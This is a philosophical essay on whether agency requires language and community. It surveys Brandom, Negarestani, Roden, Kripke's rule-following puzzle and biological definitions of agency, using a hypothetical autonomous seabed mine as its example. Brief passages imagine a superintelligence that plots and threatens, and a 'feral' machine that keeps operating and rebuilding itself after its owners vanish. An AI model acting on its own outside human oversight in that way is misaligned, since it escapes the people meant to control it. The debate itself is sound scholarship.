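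Wolfendale illustrates the limits with weight. Humans evolved to judge how heavy things are, but only in the Earth's gravity. The concept of mass has no such restriction, because its meaning comes from rules that connect it with force and acceleration, and anyone who follows those rules can work out how an object would behave on the Moon. Language made this possible, since in principle any sentence can turn out to be relevant to any other. This openness caused trouble for early researchers in artificial intelligence. For a program to reason about cooking an omelette, they had to tell it, among countless other things, that a change in the weather doesn't affect egg proteins. Animals avoid the problem because they never consider the weather, but speakers can consider it, and occasionally it matters. Wolfendale calls this ability "un-framing" a problem and takes it to be the mark of reason.

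On this view, reason consists of norms of inference that a brain happens to implement. Something else might implement them, and Wolfendale says that reason can "ensoul entirely alien somatic forms". According to Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Brassier therefore recognises no sacred limits on what we may change, and calls for the "reengineering of ourselves and our world on a more rational basis". The inhumanists would readily accept the gravel collector with nine legs, and much stranger things.

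Yet they insist that any such being must take part in giving and asking for reasons. Brassier's account of freedom shows why. He holds that a free system acts according to rules and can represent and change those rules, not that its acts are uncaused. To change a rule for a reason, the system must be able to state the rule, which requires a language.

Suppose that the seabed mine changes how it surveys for ore. If the change is judged only by the mine's own present standard, then a change that also altered the standard would automatically count as an improvement, and the mine could never go wrong. If it is judged by the diver's standard, the mine can go wrong, but only from her point of view. To *revise* its method, rather than merely change it, the mine needs a standard that it accepts but can still fail to meet. The inhumanists think that only others who can hold the mine to its commitments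 provide such a standard. On their view, something that nobody can hold to account would change but would not correct itself.

Negarestani develops this view in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) by imagining how to build an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general powers of a human mind. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, follows the construction step by step. The construction begins with an automaton, Kanzi, that has goals such as self-preservation and can sense, remember and anticipate, but has no concepts. When a monkey comes out from behind a bush and approaches a black slab, Kanzi registers a fuzzy grey thing moving but doesn't know that it is a monkey. Its builders then give it a device for making sounds and put it among automata that already speak. The other automata describe what Kanzi has seen, contradict it, and mention things it ignored because they were irrelevant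 to its goals. By comparing their reports with its own impressions, Kanzi learns to treat those impressions as one view among several and to recognize that things may not be as they seem.

Kanzi still has to learn inference. In Le's example, calling something red entitles the speaker to call it coloured but not to call it green. If another automaton points out that the red is mixed with blue, and Kanzi accepts this, "purple" becomes the right word and different conclusions follow. Kanzi grows up much as a child does, and Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) describes its teachers as "doting adult guardians". The same review lists the origin of normative judgments among the questions the book leaves open. The guardians can already reason when the story begins, so the story shows how a community could bring in a new member but not how the first community arose.

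Negarestani uses the construction against those who imagine a superintelligence with nothing in common with us. They suppose that it has organised goals, can assess its values and improve itself, and even makes threats and plots. He argues that all of this requires self-knowledge, which requires language and company. An artificial mind should therefore resemble us in having language and company, but can otherwise differ. He also thinks that we need not fear a malevolent one, because anything that really reasons can correct its aims in dialogue. This does not follow, because some people who reason well refuse all their lives to correct their aims, and a machine that could not reason in his sense might do as much damage without counting as an agent.

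### Can only others hold a thing to a standard?

One reply to the inhumanists is that the world can also prove a solitary machine wrong. If the mine expects ore and drills into basalt, the rock is basalt whatever the mine believes. An inhumanist can answer that the basalt does not show what caused the mistake. The fault may lie in the map, the drill, the surveying method or the decision to dig there, and discussing these possibilities takes other speakers. This is true, but other speakers do not settle the matter either, since a whole community may blame the map when the drill was at fault. Brandom himself recognises no official score, so agreement among speakers cannot be what makes a correction correct. Other speakers do help, because they notice things one would have missed and raise objections one would rather not hear. So far, this shows that company is a great advantage to something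 that revises itself, but perhaps not a necessity.

Roden disputes the link between freedom and rules with examples from music. For centuries teachers told composers to follow a large melodic leap with a step in the opposite direction. Work by the musicologists Paul von Hippel and David Huron implies that if some composers deliberately followed this advice, others must have deliberately broken it about as often. Melodies tend to return to the middle of their range, so a leap that lands near the top is usually followed by a move back down. Roden concludes that what musicians call rules are ways of shaping what listeners expect. When John Coltrane improvised far from the home key, he was playing with expectations, not obeying or disobeying a norm.

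The examples count against Brassier's idea that a free act always follows an acknowledged rule. They are weaker evidence about agents without language, because Coltrane could talk and had been taught a great deal of musical theory in words. An inhumanist can say that an improviser is free because he can consider afterwards whether the solo worked and change his approach, even if no rule guided him while he played.

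Nick Land, the philosopher whom Le takes to be Negarestani's chief target, offers the Bitcoin network as a counterexample. It separates genuine transactions from counterfeit ones automatically, with no community of reasoners to judge each case. Le finds Land's replies convincing, but this one does not answer Negarestani, because the network applies a standard for what counts as genuine without being able to consider whether that standard is good, as its users can when they disagree and argue about it.

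### Infants and animals

Newborn babies and dogs cannot justify anything, so if agency requires answerability, they are not agents. Many people will take this as sufficient reason to reject the view, since a dog that digs under a fence to reach a bone is plainly doing something.

Defenders reply that agency has two tiers. Dogs and babies act in the lower tier, since they have goals and pursue them. Brandom's category of the sentient and Wolfendale's simulation and control both describe this tier. Only the upper tier involves acting for reasons *as* reasons, and the requirement of shared norms applies only there. Adults draw babies, but not dogs, into the upper tier by treating their first words as claims before they can defend them. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion that dogs and babies cannot act, but it concedes that there is a kind of agency without language or norms. The main question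 is then how much something in the lower tier could do.

Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, describes how a baseball fielder gets to the place where a ball will land. Calculating the spot from the ball's speed and angle would take a lot of algebra, but the fielder only needs to run so that the ball seems to move through his field of view at a constant rate, which will bring him to the right place in time. He doesn't need reasons to do this, just as a dog doesn't need them to leap for a frisbee.

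Ward calls the two possibilities that Ferrero describes "additive" and "transformative". He compares reason to frosting on top of a cupcake on the additive view, and to chocolate baked into it on the transformative view, which he prefers. On this view, a person who leaps for a frisbee uses skills of the same general kind as a dog's, but growing up among people who discuss what they are doing has changed those skills throughout.

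The additive view does little to help the defender of two tiers. If the lower tier is complete without the upper one, it is hard to see why the lower tier could not become more capable on its own. The transformative view seems more useful, because it implies that taking away a person's reason would not leave an animal's foresight intact. But this concerns what *human* skills are like once reason has changed them, and leaves open how far the skills of something that never acquired reason might develop.

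Only Wolfendale's claim about generality limits what agents in the lower tier could do. If he is right that agents need language to go beyond the problems they were made for, those without it will always be specialists. His example of mass is a good one, since no animal has anything like that concept. But he explains how language makes generality possible without showing that nothing else could. A machine might, for instance, rewrite the format in which it stores knowledge whenever the old one proved inadequate, without anyone having discussed the change.

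### The seabed machine, alone and in company

The solitary mine belongs in the lower tier. Its control process combines information from hundreds of bodies and tracks their positions, so by Wolfendale's account it has both simulation and control. It responds to the seabed in discriminating and useful ways, which makes it sentient in Brandom's sense. When the diver says that the mine believes the slope is about to give way, she supplies the content of that belief. The mine has made no claims and undertaken no commitments, so on this view, when it closes the eastern shaft, it does not act for a reason.

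The inhumanists would add that the mine cannot question what it is doing. Its owners went bankrupt long ago, and a human miner who heard this would stop and ask what the ore was for. The mine can redesign its cutters, but it cannot take the bankruptcy as a reason to change what it does.

Someone who thinks that only another party can hold a claimant to account will not accept a private log as a substitute. Brandom counts the believer among those who keep score on a belief, so perhaps this year's mine could use the log to hold last year's mine to what it wrote. But last year's mine is not there to object if this year's misreads or deletes the entry. People do catch errors by checking their own records, which is some reason to think the log would be worth having.

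Putting a dozen mines on the same stretch of seabed changes nothing if they merely keep out of one another's way, since boulders rolling down a slope may do the same. But suppose one mine signals to the others that there is ore under the northern ridge, and some of them send crawlers there as a result. They find basalt and ask the first mine what its claim was based on. It refers them to an old survey, and they point out that the instrument was faulty. It withdraws the claim and two others based on the same survey, and the other mines stop digging on its word alone until it has replaced the instrument. If the mines generally used their signals in this way, Brandom would have to accept that they were making assertions and had thoughts of their own, even if no human ever understood the signals. Negarestani would accept them as fellow reasoners. Wennemann would also want each mine to be able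 to think of itself as a member of the group.

The verdict on whether the mines are agents has changed, although each mine digs exactly as it did before. This is less strange if agency is a status that nobody can have alone, like being a creditor. But suppose that eleven of the mines break down. The survivor can still defend its claims, and would if anyone challenged it. It would be very odd to say that it stopped being an agent when its last neighbour broke down. And if the survivor is still an agent, a factory could presumably build an exact copy that was an agent without ever having had a neighbour.

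A defender of the community requirement could deny that the copy is an agent, even though it would answer every challenge as well as the survivor. It seems more reasonable to say that an agent must be able to give and assess reasons, whether or not there is anyone to give them to. The bounded view would then require a language and the ability to answer for oneself, but not an actual community. The original mine would still not meet this requirement, because it could not recognise the diver's question as a question.

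## The view that no limits on agency can be set in advance

The requirement that an agent have actual neighbours, or at least the ability to answer them, is supposed to hold for every possible agent, but its proponents have met very few kinds. David Roden doubts that anyone could know this, and in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014) and several later papers he tries to show that the arguments for the requirement fail.

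### From human agents to all agents

Roden sets out the bounded view as an argument with five steps:

1. Some constraints on thought and agency hold for every agent.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints hold for every agent.
3. Human beings know that they are agents.
4. So human beings can correctly infer that every agent satisfies the constraints.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.

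It follows that humans can infer, before any posthuman exists, that posthumans would satisfy the constraints. The argument remains valid if we replace "the constraints" with language, company or shared norms.

Roden must be rejecting step 2, though he does not identify it by number. He accepts that posthumans would be agents, and he does not dispute that people know they are agents. He leaves open whether all agents have anything in common, since he writes of "the invariants (if any)" of interpretation. But he denies that being an agent, and knowing it, lets anyone tell what every agent must be like.

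The step he denies is sometimes valid. Someone who knows that she is a creditor can infer that every creditor has a debtor, because having a debtor is part of what it is to be a creditor. But someone who knows that she can swim cannot infer that every swimmer has arms. Whether we can infer from our own case that every agent has language depends on whether having language is part of what it is to be an agent. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have hoped to settle such questions by reflecting on what must be true for there to be any thought or action at all. They call the answers transcendental conditions.

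On the unbounded view, reflection cannot settle how much posthumans would differ from us. They might be sociable and talkative, or they might differ in ways we cannot imagine unless we create them or become posthuman ourselves.

### Technology gone feral

Roden defines posthumans by where they come from and what they have left, which lets him say what a posthuman is without saying what posthumans are like. Human beings and their technology depend on each other and form a system he calls the Wide Human, which includes things like toothbrushes and pet pigs. Something is posthuman if it, or whatever it descends from, began inside this system and now acts outside it. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis and describes posthumans as "feral technological entities".

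Posthumans might descend from altered human embryos, from computer programs that design their successors, or from some mixture of the two. Transhumanists think it would be good to improve human abilities with technology. Roden claims only that there could be posthumans, who might be no better than we are, and he does not recommend making them.

The seabed machine fits the definition fairly well. While the company was in business, the mine was part of the human system, just as a toothbrush is. Roden requires the independence to come from a change in a thing's powers, so the bankruptcy alone did not make the mine posthuman. The mine would have stopped if it had needed the company for spare parts, but it kept going because it could build new bodies and had rebuilt parts of its own control process. A shipwreck on the next ridge would also have lost its human purpose, but it would not be posthuman,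 because Roden restricts disconnection to agents in order to exclude hulks, ruins and discarded mobile phones.

Roden therefore has to say what an agent is, and his definition in *Posthuman Life* is minimal. An agent is a self-maintaining system with some degree of functional autonomy, which involves becoming useful to other things as well as using them. The definition doesn't mention language, other agents or reasons. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and getting fitter or learning a skill increases it. The mine has a good deal of functional autonomy, and the shipwreck has none.

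But this condition looks like a constraint on all agents set in advance, which Roden says nobody can give. He came to agree, and in 2018 he asked what self-maintenance is in the most general sense, and why anyone should assume that posthumans would have a fixed boundary or a normal operating range to maintain. He then dropped the condition and accepted that, as a result, the disconnection thesis no longer includes any way to tell when a disconnection has happened.

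That seems to give up too much. *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), a blog post on the book, points out that toasters are posthuman if the only limit on the concept is that human activity produced the thing. If there are further limits, it asks why we can't know them. Roden's original answer, functional autonomy, was better. It rules out toasters and shipwrecks but not the mine, and someone can accept this thin condition while denying that anybody knows in advance of a richer one, such as language or answerability. This view is more modest than the name "unbounded" suggests, but it still has content, and it is the one that conflicts with Davidson, Brandom and Wennemann.

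### Experience that does not explain itself

One of Roden's reasons for rejecting step 2 is that people learn little about their own minds just by having them. He calls an experience "dark" if having it gives a person little or no understanding of what it is. He explains that such experiences can affect what someone feels or does "without improving her capacity to describe them", in a passage quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Posthuman Life*.

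Roden's main example is time, which seems to us to flow without gaps into an open future. The phenomenologists Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that we can grasp the structure of this flow by attending to it, and thereby learn what it takes for anyone to experience a world of objects. Roden replies that nobody can tell by attending to the flow whether it really is continuous. A film also looks continuous, though it is made of separate frames. To find out whether experience is continuous, we would have to examine it in ever finer detail, which our attention and memory cannot do, just as they cannot retain very small differences between shades of a colour. If the structure of experienced time is hidden from the people who experience it, they cannot use it to determine what every possible mind must be like.

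Thomas Nagel remarked that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Roden's point about darkness is in one way more unsettling, because it suggests that we may not know very much about what it is like to be us.

This is a good argument against anyone who tries to discover the conditions of agency by introspection. It is weaker against Brandom, who starts from what speakers do in public. Roden says that their practices are dark as well, since taking part in them does not reveal what they consist in. To establish this against Brandom, he has to find something in the practices that Brandom cannot explain.

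### Adding and quadding

He finds the norm-grounding problem, which is the problem of explaining what about some creatures makes it true that they follow one norm and not another.

They might have the norm written down, like a sign on a beach that prohibits swimming. But somebody has to apply the sign, and can do so correctly or incorrectly. They have to decide, for example, whether wading counts as swimming. A second sign could allow wading up to the knees, but someone would have to apply that one too. If following a rule always required consulting another rule, nobody could ever start. Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of following a rule that shows itself in what people do, without a further rule to interpret the first. Brandom agrees. On his view, the basic norms are implicit in practice, and people wrote rules down later.

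The simplest way to find a norm in a practice is to look for a regularity in it. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the standard objection. Imagine someone who has done many sums, but only with numbers below 57. We would say that she has been adding. Kripke defines another function, "quus", as follows:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise *x* quus *y* = 5.

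Every answer she has ever given is correct for both functions. Now she meets 68 and 57 for the first time. She ought to answer 125 if she has been adding all along and 5 if she has been quadding. Her past answers don't favour either function. Giving her more sums beforehand won't help, because one can define another function that first differs from addition at 58, or at a million and one.

The same problem affects ordinary words. Roden invents the predicate "shmorse", which applies to horses that someone observes before the year 30,000 and to cats that nobody observes before then. Every time someone has correctly called a horse a "horse", "shmorse" would have been correct too. So what a person has done fits many regularities, and whatever she does next will continue one of them.

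Brandom follows Kripke in denying that her dispositions determine which rule she is following, because that would leave no room for mistakes. One such disposition is that she would have said 125 if someone had asked her, which could be true of her even if nobody ever asks. But suppose she also tends to forget to carry the one when she is tired. If her dispositions determined her rule, it would be a peculiar rule that gives different answers when she is tired, and she would be following it perfectly, whereas we wanted to say that she was adding and got it wrong.

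Brandom may dismiss dispositions too quickly. Roden mentions a proposal by the philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil, who think that a disposition is more than a list of what its owner would do. A sugar lump sealed in plastic is still soluble, though it would not dissolve if someone dropped it in water. Similarly, a person may still be disposed to add when tiredness interferes. Two people could even give the same answers although one was disposed to add and the other to quadd, because something blocked the second disposition. It is hard to know whether we can say what a disposition is a disposition *to do* without already mentioning the rule. If we can, the case against dispositions is much weaker than Brandom supposes.

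### The ticket-taker

Brandom himself answers that norms exist because creatures treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, and that they do not exist in nature independently of this treatment.

On Brandom's theory, thoughts get their content from norms. The first creatures to treat anything as correct therefore cannot have done so by *thinking* that it was correct. They must have used simpler abilities, and Brandom accepts this. He says that there were animals without language before there were speakers, and that the speakers "did not arise by magic". He imagines early hominids, without language or concepts, who beat one another with sticks for doing certain things. The beating is a sanction, and the ability to give it consists of reliable dispositions to respond differently to different things.

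He also describes a ticket-taker at a door. A ticket gives its holder the right to enter because the ticket-taker treats it as giving her that right. Responsibilities can arise in the same way. A recruit who accepted the Queen's shilling, the coin that once sealed enlistment in the British army, could face a court martial for neglecting his duties.

Roden objects that what the ticket-taker does fits any number of rules. Suppose he has opened the door to forty people with tickets and kept it shut against three without. All forty happen to have been born within five miles of the door. The next person in the queue has a ticket but was born at the other end of the country.

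| Possible rule | The forty admissions | The three refusals | The next visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit anyone with a ticket | Correct | Correct | Should get in |
| Admit anyone with a ticket who was born within five miles | Correct | Correct | Should stay out |
| Admit everybody | Correct | Mistaken | Should get in |
| Admit nobody | Mistaken | Correct | Should stay out |

Seeing what he does with the next visitor will not settle which rule is in force. If he opens the door, he may be following the rule about tickets or breaking the rule about birthplaces. On Brandom's own view, his dispositions don't settle it either, because a disposition to admit her could be a disposition to make a mistake.

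An observer who objects that nobody makes forty mistakes in a row is applying her own idea of what a sensible rule looks like, even if she is right. Brandom meant the example to explain how there could be standards before there was anyone to observe them.

### Sanctions with and without thought

Roden takes the core of this objection from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi (2003), who presents Brandom with a dilemma in *Making it Implicit*. She imagines two of his early hominids, John and Emma. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red". Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others, and later she does punish him. We can't tell from the punishment what it is for, because it would be the same whether calling the thing red had committed John to saying that it isn't blue or to saying that it isn't grue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the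 word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise.

If Emma has only a disposition to hit John, nothing determines which of the two commitments she has held him to. Brandom calls her behaviour "attributing a commitment", but Hattiangadi says that this normative vocabulary does not help. If we allowed Emma to think that John has called the thing red and so must not call it blue, it would be clear what she was punishing, but she would already have thoughts with content, which is what Brandom set out to explain. She might also apply the rule about red and blue wrongly. If she needs a further rule to apply it correctly, the regress that began with the beach sign returns.

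Emma's norms might instead depend on how others would interpret her. Brandom sometimes suggests that a community has norms if it is correctly interpreted as having them. Roden thinks that this is the most promising repair, but that it fails. If Emma's norms depend on how a competent interpreter would see her, Brandom has left the interpreter unexplained, which is the fault he found in Dennett. Roden says that whether something is interpretable is not well defined "unless we have some conception of what is doing the interpreting". Hattiangadi adds that this repair reverses the order of explanation. Norms in practice were supposed to come first and make explicit judgments possible, but here the hominids' norms depend on philosophers' explicit judgments about them.

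Roden finds it unilluminating to explain minds in terms of interpretation, though he does not conclude that the explanation is false. It defines minds as what interpreters like us would recognise, but leaves open what other interpreters there might be. This takes him from a gap in Brandom's theory to the unbounded view, because nobody can use the conditions of interpretation to limit the possible kinds of agent without first knowing what they are.

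### Closing the circle

Joseph Heath (2001), in *Brandom et les sources de la normativité*, noticed the gap two years before Hattiangadi's paper and thought that Brandom had nearly filled it. Brandom distinguishes external sanctions, such as a beating, which hurts whatever anyone thinks about norms, from internal ones. A community imposes an internal sanction if it punishes someone by taking away his right to attend the weekly festival, because this changes only what he is permitted to do. Brandom suggests that all the sanctions in a system could be internal, so that every norm would rest on other norms and nobody would have to explain norms in terms of behaviour.

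Heath doubts that such a system could survive. If someone ignored the ban and went to the festival anyway, the only response would be another ban, which he could also ignore. Eventually someone would have to physically keep him out. It is also unclear how children would learn the rules, since parents teach rules largely by withholding things until children ask politely.

Heath's own repair has the original two people check each other. Otherwise, if the ticket-taker can punish people wrongly, it seems that a third person has to punish him, and a fourth has to watch the third. The ticket-taker expects the visitor to show a ticket, and shoves her if she doesn't. The visitor expects him to let her in when she does, and shoves him if he won't. Each also expects the other to have these expectations, expects the other to expect that, and so on forever. This series is harmless when all the expectations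 in it settle on the same action, because then only that action satisfies them all, and Heath says it is the correct one.

He compares the result to an equilibrium in game theory, where each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Each player chooses as she does because of what she expects the other to do, so an observer who left out these expectations would not understand the game.

Heath also thinks the arrangement affects evolution. Many animals teach their young by reward and punishment, but as long as the animals' genes determine what they punish, their customs can't change very much. Once they can learn from one another what to punish, new customs can arise and spread without any change in the genes. This is a good reason to think that communities whose members correct one another's corrections are a distinct and important kind.

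Heath's account does not answer Hattiangadi, and Roden explains why. Expecting something is already a state with content. Without expectations, we have two bodies that affect each other until they fall into a common pattern, as two pendulum clocks on the same beam will do without agreeing on a norm. Heath gives a plausible account of what it is for two thinkers to share a norm, but he doesn't explain how there came to be thinkers.

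The repair may even weaken the view it was meant to defend. If a creature can expect things before there are any norms, then some states have content without norms, and the solitary mine may have such states too. It could expect ore at forty metres with no one to share the expectation.

Accepting Daniel Laurier's suggestion in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation* (2001) would mean making the same concession openly. He argues that the practical attitudes on which Brandom builds are best understood as having content that does not require concepts. Emma could then treat John's noise as wrong in a way that is more than a reflex but less than a judgment. This seems a sensible description of a creature halfway to language. But it means that mental states can be directed at the world before there is any language, so Brandom could claim only that *conceptual* thought depends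 on a community.

In *Implicit Norms*, Pietro Salis (2019) defends Brandom without conceding this. He thinks Hattiangadi misunderstands sanctions by treating them as mere reinforcement. Within a practice, a blow with a stick is a move in a game, and it changes what the person struck is entitled to do. Participants already know what John was punished for, so her question makes sense only to an outsider, who is like an alien trying to work out the rules from the movements. Salis also sees no obligation to explain norms in terms of something else, since causal explanations rely on notions such as necessity and possibility, which nobody has managed to reduce to plain facts either.

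He is right that a member of the audience knows why the ticket-taker turned someone away, since she has a language and has been to the theatre before. But the difficulty was about the first practice, whose members had no such background. One can treat norms as basic and decline to explain how that practice started, as many philosophers do. But Brandom's theory was supposed to show why nothing outside a community could have thoughts of its own. If norms are basic, he can still describe how human reasoning works from the inside, but he can no longer explain why there could be no other kind of thought.

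### The judge and her precedents

Brandom's later work suggests a different reply, which does not require the ticket-taker to have followed one exact rule. In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on G. W. F. Hegel, he describes a kind of reasoning that looks back over past uses of a concept and arranges some of them into a story of progress, as though a definite norm had been there all along and had gradually been discovered. His model is a judge in a system of precedent. She has to apply the law as her predecessors left it, but the earlier cases do not determine how she should decide a new one. In deciding it, she gives an account of what the law was that makes sense of most of the earlier decisions and perhaps treats a few as errors, and a later judge will treat her decision in the same way.

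A blog post, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), uses this to answer Roden. It grants that no amount of behaviour picks out exactly one norm, but argues that each condition Brandom adds leaves fewer candidates. A bare regularity in what people do fits many norms. Fewer fit if the regularity would also have held in other circumstances, and fewer still if people correct departures from it. At some point the norm may be definite enough for us to speak of beliefs and intentions. The remaining indefiniteness is useful because it gives later judges something to work out.

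This is the best of the replies. It fits real rules, since few theatres have decided what to do about half a ticket. It also explains why it seemed reasonable to say that nobody makes forty mistakes in a row. A rule that makes nearly everything the ticket-taker does a mistake is a bad description of what he is doing, much as Dennett would say that a bad prediction has missed a real pattern.

However, this would create a problem for Brandom. The judge can look back over her predecessors' decisions only because she can read them, so her kind of reasoning may explain how speakers make their norms more definite, but not how the first speakers got started. To explain that, Brandom would have to claim that corrected behaviour is already definite enough. But the mine also corrects its behaviour, as when it changes its map after drilling into basalt. A defender of the community requirement could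 reply that correction by other creatures narrows the candidates further than self-correction does. That may be true, but it would be a difference of degree, which someone would have to measure, and not a condition that every agent must meet.

### If the grounding fails

Roden concludes that we have no reason to suppose that posthuman agents would have to use language or belong to communities. He thinks this is fatal to the inhumanism of Brassier and Negarestani.

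Failing to explain how something began does not by itself refute a claim about what it requires. Every creditor needs a debtor, even if nobody knows how the first debt came about. But this follows from the meaning of "creditor". It is not obvious that thoughts need a community, and Brandom needed his theory to establish it. If the theory cannot explain how a community gives content to anything, he has not proved that thoughts need one.

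Hattiangadi's paper suggests a dilemma for the community requirement. She ends by recommending another look at dispositions, since Brandom's best ideas all seem to depend on them. If dispositions can determine which rule a creature follows, it is hard to see why the mine, which has dispositions, would need other creatures. If they cannot, a dozen creatures with dispositions to hit one another seem no better off than one. A defender of the requirement would have to show, without presupposing expectations, that dispositions suffice only when they are arranged between several creatures, as in Heath's circle, and nobody discussed here has done this.

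None of this shows that the mine is an agent. Kripke's puzzle applies to solitary systems too. If the ticket-taker's behaviour fits many rules, the marks on the mine's map fit many contents, and one can ask what makes a mark stand for ore rather than for ore until next Tuesday and basalt after that. Someone who thinks the puzzle has no answer should conclude that nobody means anything, including speakers, which helps neither side. Someone who thinks it has an answer still has to explain how that answer applies to the mine.

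Roden's argument therefore removes a reason for thinking that strange agents are impossible, but gives no reason to think they are possible. He sometimes writes as though the difference were small. He criticizes the arguments of Brandom, Davidson and the phenomenologists and infers that no constraints can be known in advance, but another argument might succeed where theirs failed. He relies mainly on imagined cases to make strange agents seem possible. The most important is an agent that can alter any part of itself, and he accepts that perhaps nothing very close to it is possible in a world like ours.

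*Note on Anthropocentrism* raises a different doubt, about whether posthumans would remain strange to us. People have revised their concepts before, including their concept of action as they learned more about how they act. Disconnection may be only an extreme case of this. The possibility it raises is that posthumans might have a conception of agency that covers both them and us, and that explains in retrospect why we could not understand it. If so, they would be strange to us only in the way that a later science is strange to an earlier one. This is compatible with the unbounded view, since we still couldn't work out the later conception in advance, but it counts against the idea that they and we would have no common measure.

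### Deciding about beings that do not exist yet

If we can't predict what posthumans would be like, we can't predict how much they would matter morally. Roden grants that people may reasonably give more consideration to humans than to the nonhuman creatures they know about. But this does not rule out lives worth considering that have almost nothing in common with ours. He thinks any judgment about such lives has to wait until some exist, and that serious ethics on the subject would require us to "make posthumans, or become posthuman".

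Anyone deciding whether to allow such agents could find out what they would be like only by creating them. Doing so would also change who has a say. A parliament might approve a technology that produced agents with as good a claim to vote as its own members, or agents with no use for voting. Roden calls this an impasse and does not claim to have a way out.

The seemingly obvious policy of caution assumes that we could recognise dangerous technologies in time. Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* that techniques developed for one purpose keep speeding up others in unexpected places, so no one can foresee the result. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares the situation to a bridge that we might notice only after crossing it. The reviewer is surprised that the book still ends rather optimistically, suggesting that what looks like a moral danger from our side might be a chance to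 discover valuable kinds of life.

The surprise is reasonable, because if we know nothing about the value of posthuman lives, we have no more reason to hope than to fear. We also know some things that bear on the decision. If sediment from the seabed machine were killing the fish on which a coastal town lived, the townspeople would have a strong objection even if they didn't know whether the machine's existence was worth anything to the machine. Roden is right that we couldn't complete a moral assessment of such beings before they existed, but we could assess much of how they would affect us.

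The reviewer also complains that Roden does not separate agency clearly enough from *moral* agency. Something might act very capably without being able to recognise an obligation. When Roden discusses moral autonomy, he describes it in Kantian terms, as the ability to reflect on one's desires and principles and decide which to act on. By that measure, posthumans who reflected better than we do would be more moral than we are. The reviewer replies that this leaves out motivation and feeling, since a being might reason faultlessly about the town and its fish without caring what happened to either.

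## The view that agency needs neither language nor society

Roden argues that nobody has proved that every agent must speak or belong to a community. Other philosophers oppose the bounded view more directly, by defining agency without mentioning speech or community. Some base their definitions on what living things do, and others on how a system works, whatever it is made of. If one of these definitions is right, the seabed machine could be an agent even though it cannot answer the diver.

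### The spider and the puppeteer

In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking with a spider whose legs a child is moving with strings. The legs might move in exactly the same way in both cases, but only the walking spider is doing anything. Steward explains in *Animal Agency* (2022) that this seems to be the same as the difference between raising your arm and having someone else lift it.

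The standard conception of agency faces a problem if being active is the same thing in people as in spiders. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* explain why. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intentions cannot explain what makes a walking spider active. If being active is the same thing in people, intentions cannot explain what makes them active either.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the same thing makes people and spiders active. A candle and a light bulb can each be lit or unlit, but only the candle burns. Similarly, intentions might make people active while something simpler makes spiders active. But human behaviour gives Frankfurt some support. Steward mentions people who absent-mindedly scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery. They are doing these things, although they don't intend to and may not even want to.

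Tyler Burge finds agency in creatures much simpler than spiders. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) argues that a paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, performs a primitive kind of action, because the whole organism swims in a coordinated way that serves its needs. The natural norms are standards of functioning well that apply to an organism whether or not it can understand them. Burge is much more reluctant to attribute minds. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that attributing representations of the world to plants or thermostats does not help explain them. On his view, a creature can act without having any beliefs, which Davidson thought impossible.

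Steward is not sure that the paramecium acts. Research from the 1920s and 1930s found that which way it swims depends on a fairly small number of factors, such as water temperature and acidity. If those factors fix every movement, nothing is left for the paramecium to settle. A cow wandering across a field, by contrast, might have wandered a little differently even if everything beforehand had been the same. On the view Steward sketches, only a creature that can settle something in this way is an agent. This view might exclude the seabed machine if its control process always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but not because the machine lacks language.

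### What makes a bacterium an agent

The most detailed definition drawn from living things comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They require three things of an agent:

- individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help;
- interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system is an active source of its interactions with its surroundings;
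- normativity, meaning that what it does can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer to be one, and so on without end. Brandom ended a similar regress of interpreters with speakers, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues end this one with living cells, which continually rebuild themselves and their membranes.

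It is surprisingly hard to say what makes an agent the source of what it does. The agent need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor is it enough to measure whether the agent or its surroundings has more influence from moment to moment. Someone diving into the sea and someone falling off the same cliff differ physically for only a fraction of a second. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. They write *S* for the state of the agent, *E* for the state of the environment, and *Q* for all the conditions on their interaction:

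*dS/dt* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

*dE/dt* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The last equation distinguishes them because, for some period *T*, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*. For example, the diver's muscles take her off solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down.

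Not everything a system causes is an action. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but no goal or norm of hers governs them. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the warming meets a need of the kitten's, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium does act when it swims towards food, because it produces the movement itself and the movement serves its own needs.

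A bacterium's norms come from the way it stays in existence. It is a network of chemical processes, each of which depends on others and would run down without them. The network also depends on outside conditions, such as a supply of sugar. The bacterium therefore has to do certain things to go on existing, and it can fail to do them whether or not anyone is watching. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow its orbit. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a self-sustaining network of this kind that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help to sustain it.

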